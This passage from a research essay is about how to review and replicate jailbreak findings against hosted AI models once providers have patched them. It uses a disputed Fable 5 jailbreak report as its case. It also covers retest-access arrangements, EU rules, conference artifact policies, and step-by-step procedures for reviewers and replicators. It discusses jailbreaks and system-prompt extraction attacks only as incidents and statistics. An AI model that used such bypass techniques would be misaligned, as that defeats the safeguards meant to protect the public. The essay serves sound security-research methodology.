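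She is well qualified to judge the report, and she said in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to review the report, and she describes reading it, not repeating its tests. Fable 5 was already offline when she published her account. Her review is good evidence of what the Amazon team claimed to have done, but much weaker evidence that someone else would have received the same replies to the same requests.

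Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the export controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they questioned whether the jailbreak reports showed offensive capabilities at all and said other models, including GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They knew from their own work what such models could do but could not have repeated the Amazon team's tests.

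Anthropic's later account differs from Moussouris's on one point. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, whereas Moussouris describes scripts the researchers assembled by hand to test repairs. Both may be describing the same files, but a reader would need the original transcripts to see how much of the work the model did.

Anthropic's description also changed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said company officials had assured the government that the report did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems. On 30 June Anthropic called the technique a "reported bypass" and a borderline case, and announced a classifier to block it. These descriptions can be consistent, because Anthropic had set the safeguards to block some harmless work as a precaution. But a replicator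 who relied on the first one would have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

The number of reports is unclear. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, mentions researchers at Amazon and several other companies. CyberScoop mentions Amazon and one other researcher, while Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. SecurityWeek covered a separate claim, which an AI researcher had posted publicly. Anthropic replied that the post showed the model continuing after a conversational refusal, and that this did not defeat the separate classifiers. Anyone trying to replicate "the Fable 5 jailbreak" has to specify which of these claims they mean.

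The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said that the US government's CAISI had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Neither statement includes a success rate. CAISI may have tested the earlier safeguards before the launch, when Anthropic was already working with the government, so we can't tell from Anthropic's statement whether CAISI ever tried the Amazon technique on them.

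| Claim | Who could check it | What everyone else had |
|---|---|---|
| The technique got past the earlier safeguards | Amazon before the shutdown; Anthropic; CAISI, if it had the prompts | Anthropic's confirmation, without a success rate |
| The replies contained only routine defensive work | Anyone with the full report and transcripts | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Other models can find the same flaws | Anyone with the code samples and prompts | Anthropic's list of the models it had tested |
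| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anyone with the prompts, after 1 July | Anthropic's figure |

Only the claim about the earlier safeguards has to be tested on the old system. If Amazon and Anthropic published the code samples, outsiders could test the claim about other models on whichever of those models are still available. Companies approved to use Mythos 5 could test a little more because they had access to Fable 5's underlying model, but they couldn't find out what Fable 5's old classifier would have blocked.

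Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier in place. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic's figure of over 99% contradicts the first prediction, at least for the exact technique in the report. The company concedes the second, acknowledging that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defensive tasks that triggered the classifier now went to a weaker model.

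CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for such disputes. The agencies would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models and assess how serious it is. This would have answered the main question about Fable 5 if Anthropic had kept the old safeguards available for testing. But the agencies would also authorise what becomes public, so a researcher might still be unable to publish a confirmed finding.

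### Four ways to give access

A provider can keep the old version available to everyone until a published retirement date, limit access to vetted researchers, give a copy to a trusted third party, or run a replicator's tests itself.

| Arrangement | Fidelity | Cost | Risk | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public snapshot with a retirement date | High for the weights, often low for the filters | High if few customers still use it | High if the old filters stay in place | High |
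| Restricted endpoint for vetted researchers | High if the provider keeps every layer | Moderate, or low if it opens only on set days | Moderate | Moderate, because the provider selects the researchers |
| Copy held by a trusted third party | High if the copy includes the serving software | High, because the holder needs suitable hardware and security | Low for misuse, but a second copy can be stolen | High |
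| Provider runs a sealed script | High | Low | Low | Low unless an outsider watches |

A public snapshot is the simplest choice for a weakness that can't do much harm, such as a flaw in how a model counts. It doesn't suit a dangerous jailbreak, because the provider would have to add the new filter to the old snapshot to protect the public, and replicators could then no longer test the original system.

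The provider can keep the old filters running on an endpoint that only selected users can reach. It can record every request, switch off web access and close the endpoint after a few weeks. Mythos 5 shows that a provider can run a less protected version of a powerful model for selected users. Governments may take the risk seriously, however. In late June the US let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to organisations that officials had approved.

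Giving the copy to a third party, such as a government testing institute, is the best protection against a provider that does not want a finding confirmed. It also gives thieves a second place to steal the model's weights, which for a leading model are worth far more to them than one old jailbreak. The arrangement makes most sense when the provider and a government disagree about the facts, as they did over Fable 5, and the holder should then be independent of both.

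A sealed script exposes the least. The replicator writes a program that sends the prompts and counts the results, and the provider runs it unchanged. The obvious weakness is that the provider could adjust the stored system after reading the prompts. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the order of events:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the complete stored copy, including its filters and instructions.
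2. The replicator publishes a hash of the script, which contains a rule for generating prompts but no finished prompts.
3. Both sides use a number that neither controls, such as the result of a later public lottery draw, to choose the prompts.
4. The provider runs the script while an outside witness checks that the copy and the script match their hashes.
5. The witness receives every reply, including errors, and gives the replicator the counts and any replies that are safe to share.

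The provider learns which prompts the script will send only after it can no longer change the copy without the witness noticing. The replicator therefore no longer has to trust the provider's account of the result, but still has to trust the witness.

The main objection to all four arrangements is misuse, because attackers would want access to a system with a known hole. If a jailbreak produces instructions for making weapons, even one successful reply could be harmful, so only a sealed script with tightly controlled replies would be reasonable. Most other jailbreaks can be retested with mild requests. An old model's abilities may also become less dangerous as newer public models match them, and the provider could then give more people access.

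Cost is a weaker objection to retesting than to public service. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. That is a good reason not to run every old model all year, but an endpoint that opens one day a month would use the hardware for about 3% of the year, and replicators could pay for their own requests. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one commenter made the same argument but noted that the cost rises if the old software is hard to install. The provider can check for this by starting the stored copy once, soon after making it.

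Governments can end access too. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it would have closed a restricted endpoint to foreign researchers. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Research groups in several countries should therefore not all depend on one endpoint in the United States.

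### Checking that the old version is running

A replicator who gets access still needs to know that they are testing the promised version. This matters most when the original attack fails, because the provider may have served the repaired system, by mistake or on purpose.

Providers don't always disclose the limits they place on a model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's reversal on 10 June, the day after the model's launch. The model name on a retest endpoint is therefore not enough to establish that the endpoint serves the system originally tested.

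The best evidence that the retest endpoint runs the earlier model comes from harmless replies that the first team collected before its report. The replicator sends the same prompts to the endpoint and compares the answers, using the methods for detecting changed models. The first team should leave some of these prompts out of its report so that the provider can't easily recognise them. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the filters are also the same.

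Checking which filter is running requires requests that the filter only narrowly blocks or allows. The new Fable 5 classifier blocks more routine coding requests than the old one, so a replicator could use such requests to tell the two apart. Suppose the first team had sent 200 ordinary debugging requests before the fix, and the service had blocked five. If the retest endpoint blocks 28 of the same 200, it is probably not running the old filter. The 95% intervals for the block rates are about 1% to 6% before the fix and 10% to 19% on the retest. A similar number of blocks would suggest that the old filter is still running, and the evidence would be stronger if the same requests were blocked both times.

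If these comparisons leave doubt about whether the endpoint runs the earlier system, an auditor with access to the provider's machines can check using a hash. The provider must have published the hash of the stored copy when the report arrived, so that the auditor can compare it with the hash of the files the endpoint loads. The auditor also has to confirm that there is no extra filter between the endpoint and the researcher, because a filter outside the stored copy would not change the hash.

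Saved requests also help, but providers may not keep them for long. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. When a report arrives, the provider should set aside the researcher's original requests and replies before they expire. It can then rerun the requests on the stored copy and compare the replies to check whether the copy behaves like the system the researcher used.

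### What EU rules require

European Union law gives some outside evaluators access to AI models, but it doesn't clearly require providers to keep old versions for them. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider follows the rules or to investigate serious risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means. Researchers can't use this power themselves. The article has no specific rule for superseded versions. The Commission could perhaps request one that still exists, but the article doesn't oblige the provider to have kept it.

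The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign it. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that are as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

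If a provider has fixed a weakness with a filter, access to a version with few safeguards could help a replicator, because the underlying model may be the same. As with Mythos 5, such access would not show whether the earlier filter failed. The commitment also no longer clearly covers a model once a newer one replaces it as the most capable on the market.

The code requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after a model's release. A similar rule for the systems themselves could cover a much shorter period. If signatories had to keep the complete system for a year after fixing a reported weakness, and run sealed scripts on it, most replicators would have time to read the finding, prepare a test and get a result.

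## Reviewing, comparing and replicating findings after the fix

Until providers offer retest access, referees and replicators will usually have to judge a finding without access to the system that failed. Conference rules make this more likely. USENIX, which runs one of the leading academic security conferences, expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if the researchers didn't tell the provider before submitting it and don't give a convincing ethical reason for the delay, so the provider usually knows about the weakness before the referees do.

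This rule protects users, but review takes much longer than many fixes. In the first round for the 2026 conference, authors submitted on 26 August 2025, could reply to referees from 6 November and received a decision on 4 December, 100 days after submitting. Anthropic had a new classifier in front of Claude Fable 5 within 19 days of the order that took the model offline. If a referee asks in November for 20 more attempts, or for a test from another account, it may be impossible for anyone outside the provider to run them.

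USENIX stopped offering major revisions in 2026. A paper that needs changes now gets at most two weeks for them, supervised by a referee called a shepherd. That is enough time to rescore saved replies or run an open-weight model, so referees should mainly ask for this kind of work.

Referees can't easily try the attack themselves either. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers from sharing any information about a submission with "unsanctioned LLMs". On a strict reading, a reviewer who sends the paper's prompts to a hosted model breaks this rule. The reviewer would also learn little from the test if the provider had already fixed the weakness.

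### Comparing attacks and defences

A paper on a new attack normally compares it with older attacks, called baselines. After the provider has fixed the system, neither a baseline's published success rate nor a rerun shows which attack is stronger. Suppose an older attack has a published success rate of 80%, and a new one succeeds 60% of the time on today's system. The new attack looks worse, but it was tested after the provider repaired the system. If researchers rerun the older attack today and it succeeds 3% of the time, the new one looks 20 times better, but the provider may have built a filter specifically against the older one.

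Even ordinary version changes can distort such comparisons. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in a model's hidden instructions and tried to extract it with 16 known attacks, making about 1,000 attempts per snapshot. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 snapshot. If one paper measured the attacks on the January snapshot and another tested a defence on the November snapshot, a useless defence would appear to stop 71% of the successful attacks.

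A later paper can also attribute the effect of the provider's fix to its own defence. Suppose the defence is a program that rewrites users' requests before they reach a hosted model. With the program running, an attack with a published success rate of 80% succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. If the attack now succeeds in only 4 of 100 attempts without the program, the defence accounts for at most two percentage points of the drop, and even that difference could be due to chance.

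Authors can avoid this error by testing with and without the defence on the same day, in random order. If the attack rarely succeeds even without the defence, they can't use the hosted system to tell whether the defence works. They then need an open-weight model on which the attack still succeeds.

In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes a rule that the researcher Anna Rogers proposed in 2023, that reviewers can't require a baseline unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. This is a sensible limit. Authors may still report results from hosted models as observations from a particular date, but they should rank attacks by testing them on a model they can keep a copy of.

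Most published papers don't give enough detail to show whether two results come from the same system. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 53 papers (73.6%) didn't identify their models precisely enough for reproduction, and that another nine had this problem in part of the work. None of the papers discussed the problem. Some of the 72 papers used language models as security tools instead of attacking them, so the figure isn't specific to jailbreak research.

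Evertz and colleagues tried to rebuild a published hate-speech detector, but the original paper named its model only as GPT-4. The detector found 82% of the hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and only 41% with another. A replicator who chose the second snapshot could easily have concluded that the published results were exaggerated.

### What artifact rules require

Artifacts are the code, data and other material behind a paper. For its 2026 conference, USENIX made acceptance conditional on authors sharing their artifacts publicly or giving a convincing reason not to. Authors could also choose to have a committee check whether the artifacts worked and whether they gave the published results. IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, "strongly encouraged" authors to share artifacts for accepted papers in 2026.

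Such rules have had limited success. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) summarises a study of machine-learning papers at four top security conferences over a decade. Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts, and 44% of those ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code available. Introducing artifact committees didn't significantly increase the share of papers with available artifacts.

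Hosted models fit these rules poorly. USENIX's *Submission instructions* require authors who submit a live web service to keep it available throughout the evaluation, which they can't do for a provider's model. In the first round for 2026, evaluators began discussing the optional checks with authors on 6 February, 164 days after the papers were due. For 2027, USENIX's separate page on machine-learning papers requires a description of the attacker and the parts of the system under attack, but it has no rule on hosted models.

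A study of hosted models can still earn the highest badge. The website secartifacts, which publishes the results of artifact evaluations, lists *Chasing Shadows* and a study of censorship in Chinese language-model services as available, functional and reproduced. But readers can't tell from a "reproduced" badge whether the evaluators sent new requests to the services, which would amount to a replication, or merely recalculated the results from saved replies.

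Authors can state in a sentence or two which open-science commitments a study met and why it didn't meet the others. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that this is more informative than a badge. For example, a jailbreak paper might state that its authors have released all replies and scoring code, but that outsiders haven't been able to repeat the hosted test since 12 March.

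A new USENIX rule for 2027 should help with disputes over the record. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload artifacts and may not change them until the evaluation ends, so referees can be confident that authors didn't adjust the transcripts after a later fix. If part of the record is too dangerous to publish, authors can still show it to referees in confidence.

Confidential evaluation doesn't preserve the record, because USENIX tells its artifact evaluators not to keep any of the material. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends the restricted-access option of archives such as Zenodo. These archives keep the files permanently, but the authors decide who may see them, so a sceptical replicator might still prefer an independent custodian.

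The NeurIPS handbook tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This could be a problem for participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, whose terms forbid publication without the company's consent. Anthropic could block their papers if the handbook is read literally. USENIX's 2026 guidelines are more flexible, because authors can argue for a different timeline and can report through an organisation that coordinates disclosure.

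Replicators also need somewhere to publish. USENIX invited replication papers for 2026, including studies of why earlier work fails to replicate, but it doesn't accept them for 2027. NeurIPS, by contrast, has a 2026 track for confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The track covers claims published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences and journals, so a failed replication of a security-conference paper may not qualify.

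### A procedure for reviewers

A referee can still check much of a finding after the fix:

1. **Narrow the claim to a system and a date.** "Model A is vulnerable" should become "between 2 and 3 March, 80 of 100 attempts succeeded against this snapshot through the API". Evertz and colleagues recommend that authors give the exact version, the access method and the access date.
2. **Inspect the record.** It should include failed attempts, plain requests and harmless controls, with the time of each. The referee should check that the test ended before the fix and that the model named in the replies is the one in the paper.
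3. **Rescore some of the saved outputs.** The referee draws a random sample from both the successes and the failures. If the paper reports 80 successes in 100 attempts and the referee rejects 6 of 20 sampled successes, the true number is probably nearer 56 and could be anywhere from about 38 to 68, before adding any successes that the judge missed.
4. **Examine the open-weight results.** These show whether the method works on a model that others can test, but the paper must identify this model precisely too.
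5. **Ask for confirmation from the provider or a second team.** Referees have to keep the submission confidential, so the authors must supply the evidence, with their names removed. USENIX's 2026 guidelines already ask them to state whom they told about the weakness and what happened.

Open-weight results need more care than they usually get. Evertz and colleagues tested versions of CodeLlama 7B that store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At four bits, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time on the version distributed by Ollama and 58% on the one distributed by TheBloke. A paper that names only "CodeLlama 7B" could therefore mislead a replicator as badly as one that names only "GPT-4".

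Researchers also tend to generalise too far from the models they tested, a problem Evertz and colleagues found in 34 of the 72 papers. In interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) treats when an open model can explain a closed one as a research problem in itself. A referee should not accept a claim about a hosted system just because a similar attack worked on an open one.

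| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete saved record | The published rate follows from the replies, and a stricter judge agrees | The replies came from the stated system |
| Results on a stored open-weight model | The attack works on that model | The hosted system had the weakness |
| Provider's acknowledgement without figures | A weakness of the reported kind existed | How often the attack worked |
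| Provider's rerun on the old system, with counts | The weakness existed, at about the stated rate | Other accounts or regions had the same weakness |
| Second team's test before the fix | The weakness existed for more than one team, at about the stated rate | Which layer of the system was at fault |
| Evidence that the system changed | A later failure has a possible explanation | The attack ever worked |

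When the evidence is weak, the referee should usually ask for a narrower claim rather than reject the paper. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar principle for papers claiming that an advanced model is safe enough. Under this proposal, public release of the prompts, code and version details supports an ordinary empirical claim, and a confidential review supports a strong but qualified one. If even a confidential review is impossible, the claim can provide context but cannot be the paper's main empirical result.

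The strictest level would be unfair if reviewers applied it unchanged to papers about attacks. It deals with material that authors withhold, but after a fix, the provider has removed the system. A team could publish everything it has and still fail to meet the standard for public disclosure, which includes instructions "sufficient to rerun the claim". Rejecting such papers would also let a provider keep a finding out of the literature by fixing the flaw quickly.

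Another part of the proposal, more useful here, would have authors list each safety claim with its scope, the material needed to check it, and any uncertainty caused by changes to the model or its deployment. A jailbreak paper would list separately the claims that an attack worked at least once, that it worked 80% of the time, and that one model was weaker than another. A referee could then accept the first and ask the authors to qualify the other two.

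### A procedure for replicators

Replicators should decide in advance how many attempts to make and what result would count as a replication. They can then work through these steps:

1. **Confirm the endpoint.** Use the provider's own API, not an unofficial service. Check that the original snapshot is still available and that the replies name it. Record any difference in account, region or settings.
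2. **Run the controls.** Send the harmless prompts and the plain harmful requests from the original record, and run the attack on the stored open-weight model. If the open-weight result has collapsed, find the mistake before testing the hosted system.
3. **Repeat the original test.** Use the same prompts, number of attempts and judge. Score the old and new replies together, without their dates.
4. **Try variants from the same stated category.** Generate them by the original team's rule, not by searching until something works.
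5. **Choose a verdict for each claim, with a date.** Publish the counts behind it.

Replicators should run the original code on an isolated machine, with an API key that has a spending limit, because the code may have security problems of its own. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites a study by Rani and Rossow of 509 artifacts from top security venues. After removing false alarms, they judged that 41.6% of the most common problems in the code were potential security concerns in practical use.

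| Verdict | When to use it | What readers may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | The attack succeeds again, clearly more often than plain requests | The weakness exists now, and the original claim is much more credible |
| Not replicated, change documented | The attack fails, and dated evidence other than the failure shows that the system changed after the original test | The failure is very weak evidence against the original claim |
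| Not replicated, cause unknown | The attack fails, and there is no such evidence | The claim remains unconfirmed. A fix, another change or an error could explain the failure |
| Original claim contradicted | Evidence about the old system or the original record conflicts with the claim | The claim is probably wrong as published |

A failed test on the current system almost never justifies the verdict "original claim contradicted", because the replicator would have to show that no relevant layer had changed, which outsiders can rarely do. A failed test on a faithful copy of the old system would be better evidence, as would saved replies that people read and find harmless. Such evidence may contradict only one of the original claims. For example, if rescoring cuts 80 successes to 15, the published rate is wrong but the weakness may still be real.

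When a replication partly succeeds, each claim needs its own verdict. If an attack's success rate falls from 80% to 30%, the replicator has confirmed that the weakness exists but not its original rate. If the published prompts all fail but most fresh variants succeed, the replicator has confirmed the claim about the category of attack but not the one about those prompts.

Readers need to know the date of a replication verdict because verdicts can change quickly. When OpenAI couldn't reproduce Green's finding about encrypted reasoning in 2026, the right verdict was "not replicated, cause unknown". Panfilov and colleagues replicated the basic flaw in July. After the providers' repairs in August, the right verdict on a failed attempt would have been "not replicated, change documented".

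### A hypothetical replication

In this invented case, one team finds a jailbreak in a hosted model and reports it. Another team, which has the full record, repeats the test about seven weeks later.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 March | First team tests the hosted model | 80 of 100 attempts succeed |
| 2–3 March | First team runs the same test on a stored open-weight model | 71 of 100 succeed |
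| 4 March | First team reports the weakness | The provider confirms receipt |
| 7 March | Harmless monitoring probes detect a change | The answers shift and stay different |
| 20 April | Second team tests the same hosted model name | 2 of 100 succeed |
| 20 April | Second team tests the stored model | 69 of 100 succeed |

Chance can't reasonably explain the fall on the hosted model, where the 95% intervals are about 71% to 87% for the first test and 1% to 7% for the second. The stored model gave nearly the same result both times, so the second team's scripts probably work and its judge still detects successful replies. The harmless controls also got normal answers, which makes a general fault in the service unlikely.

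The monitoring data show that the hosted system changed between the two tests, so a fix is a good explanation for the failed replication, especially as the change came three days after the report. The right verdict is "not replicated, change documented".

But the provider may have released an unrelated update on 7 March that happened to stop the attack. At the average rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues measured, a random change would fall in a given three-day period about 0.7% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the second team would probably have considered any change in the 47 days between the report and the retest a possible fix. A random change would fall within those 47 days about 10% of the time, or about 70% for an alias that changes every 39 days on average.

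The original claim could also be wrong, and the stored model can't rule this out. The first team might have recorded the wrong model name, used a judge that misread this model's replies, or invented the transcripts. In any of these cases, the second team could still have got 2 successes in 100 attempts, and the provider could have changed the system on 7 March.

Rescoring the first team's replies would test the judge. If independent readers accepted 76 of the 80 successes, a lenient judge could no longer explain the high rate. Records could still be mislabelled or invented, and a hash published before the report would not rule out either.

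A dated notice from the provider could resolve much of this uncertainty. If the provider reported changing the hidden instructions on 7 March in response to the jailbreak, the second team would have a documented fix that matched the monitoring data. If the provider reported only a narrow input filter, the match would be less convincing, because such a filter shouldn't affect harmless probes. The shift on 7 March would then probably have another cause, even if the filter stopped the attack.

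If the notice also reported that the attack succeeded in 78 of 100 attempts in the provider's own test before the fix and in 1 of 100 after it, readers would have good evidence for both the original finding and the repair. The second team's verdict would stay the same, since that team never saw the attack work.

If the provider got only 5 successes in 100 attempts on the old system, the two sides would disagree about the original success rate. The provider has an interest in a low number, and it might have used different settings or a different judge. The published verdict should become "original claim contradicted" only if the teams can compare the transcripts and rule out those differences.

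### Does a fixed weakness still matter?

One objection to this work is that researchers should spend their time on weaknesses that still exist, because people use the current system. Money is also a constraint, as the study of hidden reasoning showed.

A fixed weakness can return, however. Dropbox and Xint both found related weaknesses after OpenAI made repairs. A newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo was also easier to attack than an older one, although this doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed a weakness and then reintroduced it. Researchers who keep the old prompts, category and success rate can test each new version for the same problem.

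While one provider repairs its model, other providers' models may have the same weakness. The attack on hidden dimensions affected services from both OpenAI and Google, and the flaw in encrypted reasoning affected three providers. A confirmed finding gives other companies a better reason to check their systems than one that nobody could reproduce. They still have to test their own models, because an attack that works on one model often fails on another.

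The third reason is accountability. The public can't judge whether a provider responded quickly and honestly without knowing whether the reported weakness was real. Checking whether it was real also protects providers, since a false claim can damage a company's reputation long after its model has changed. In the Fable 5 dispute, people kept arguing about the evidence after the model returned.

The objection does hold for many small findings. A dated record is enough if one prompt produced a mildly inappropriate reply on a model that has since been retired, and the authors claimed nothing more general. A customer choosing a model today should also give more weight to a test of the current system than to a careful reconstruction of last year's. If a provider has already confirmed a finding with its own counts from the old system, another team would usually learn more by testing new variants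 on the current system.
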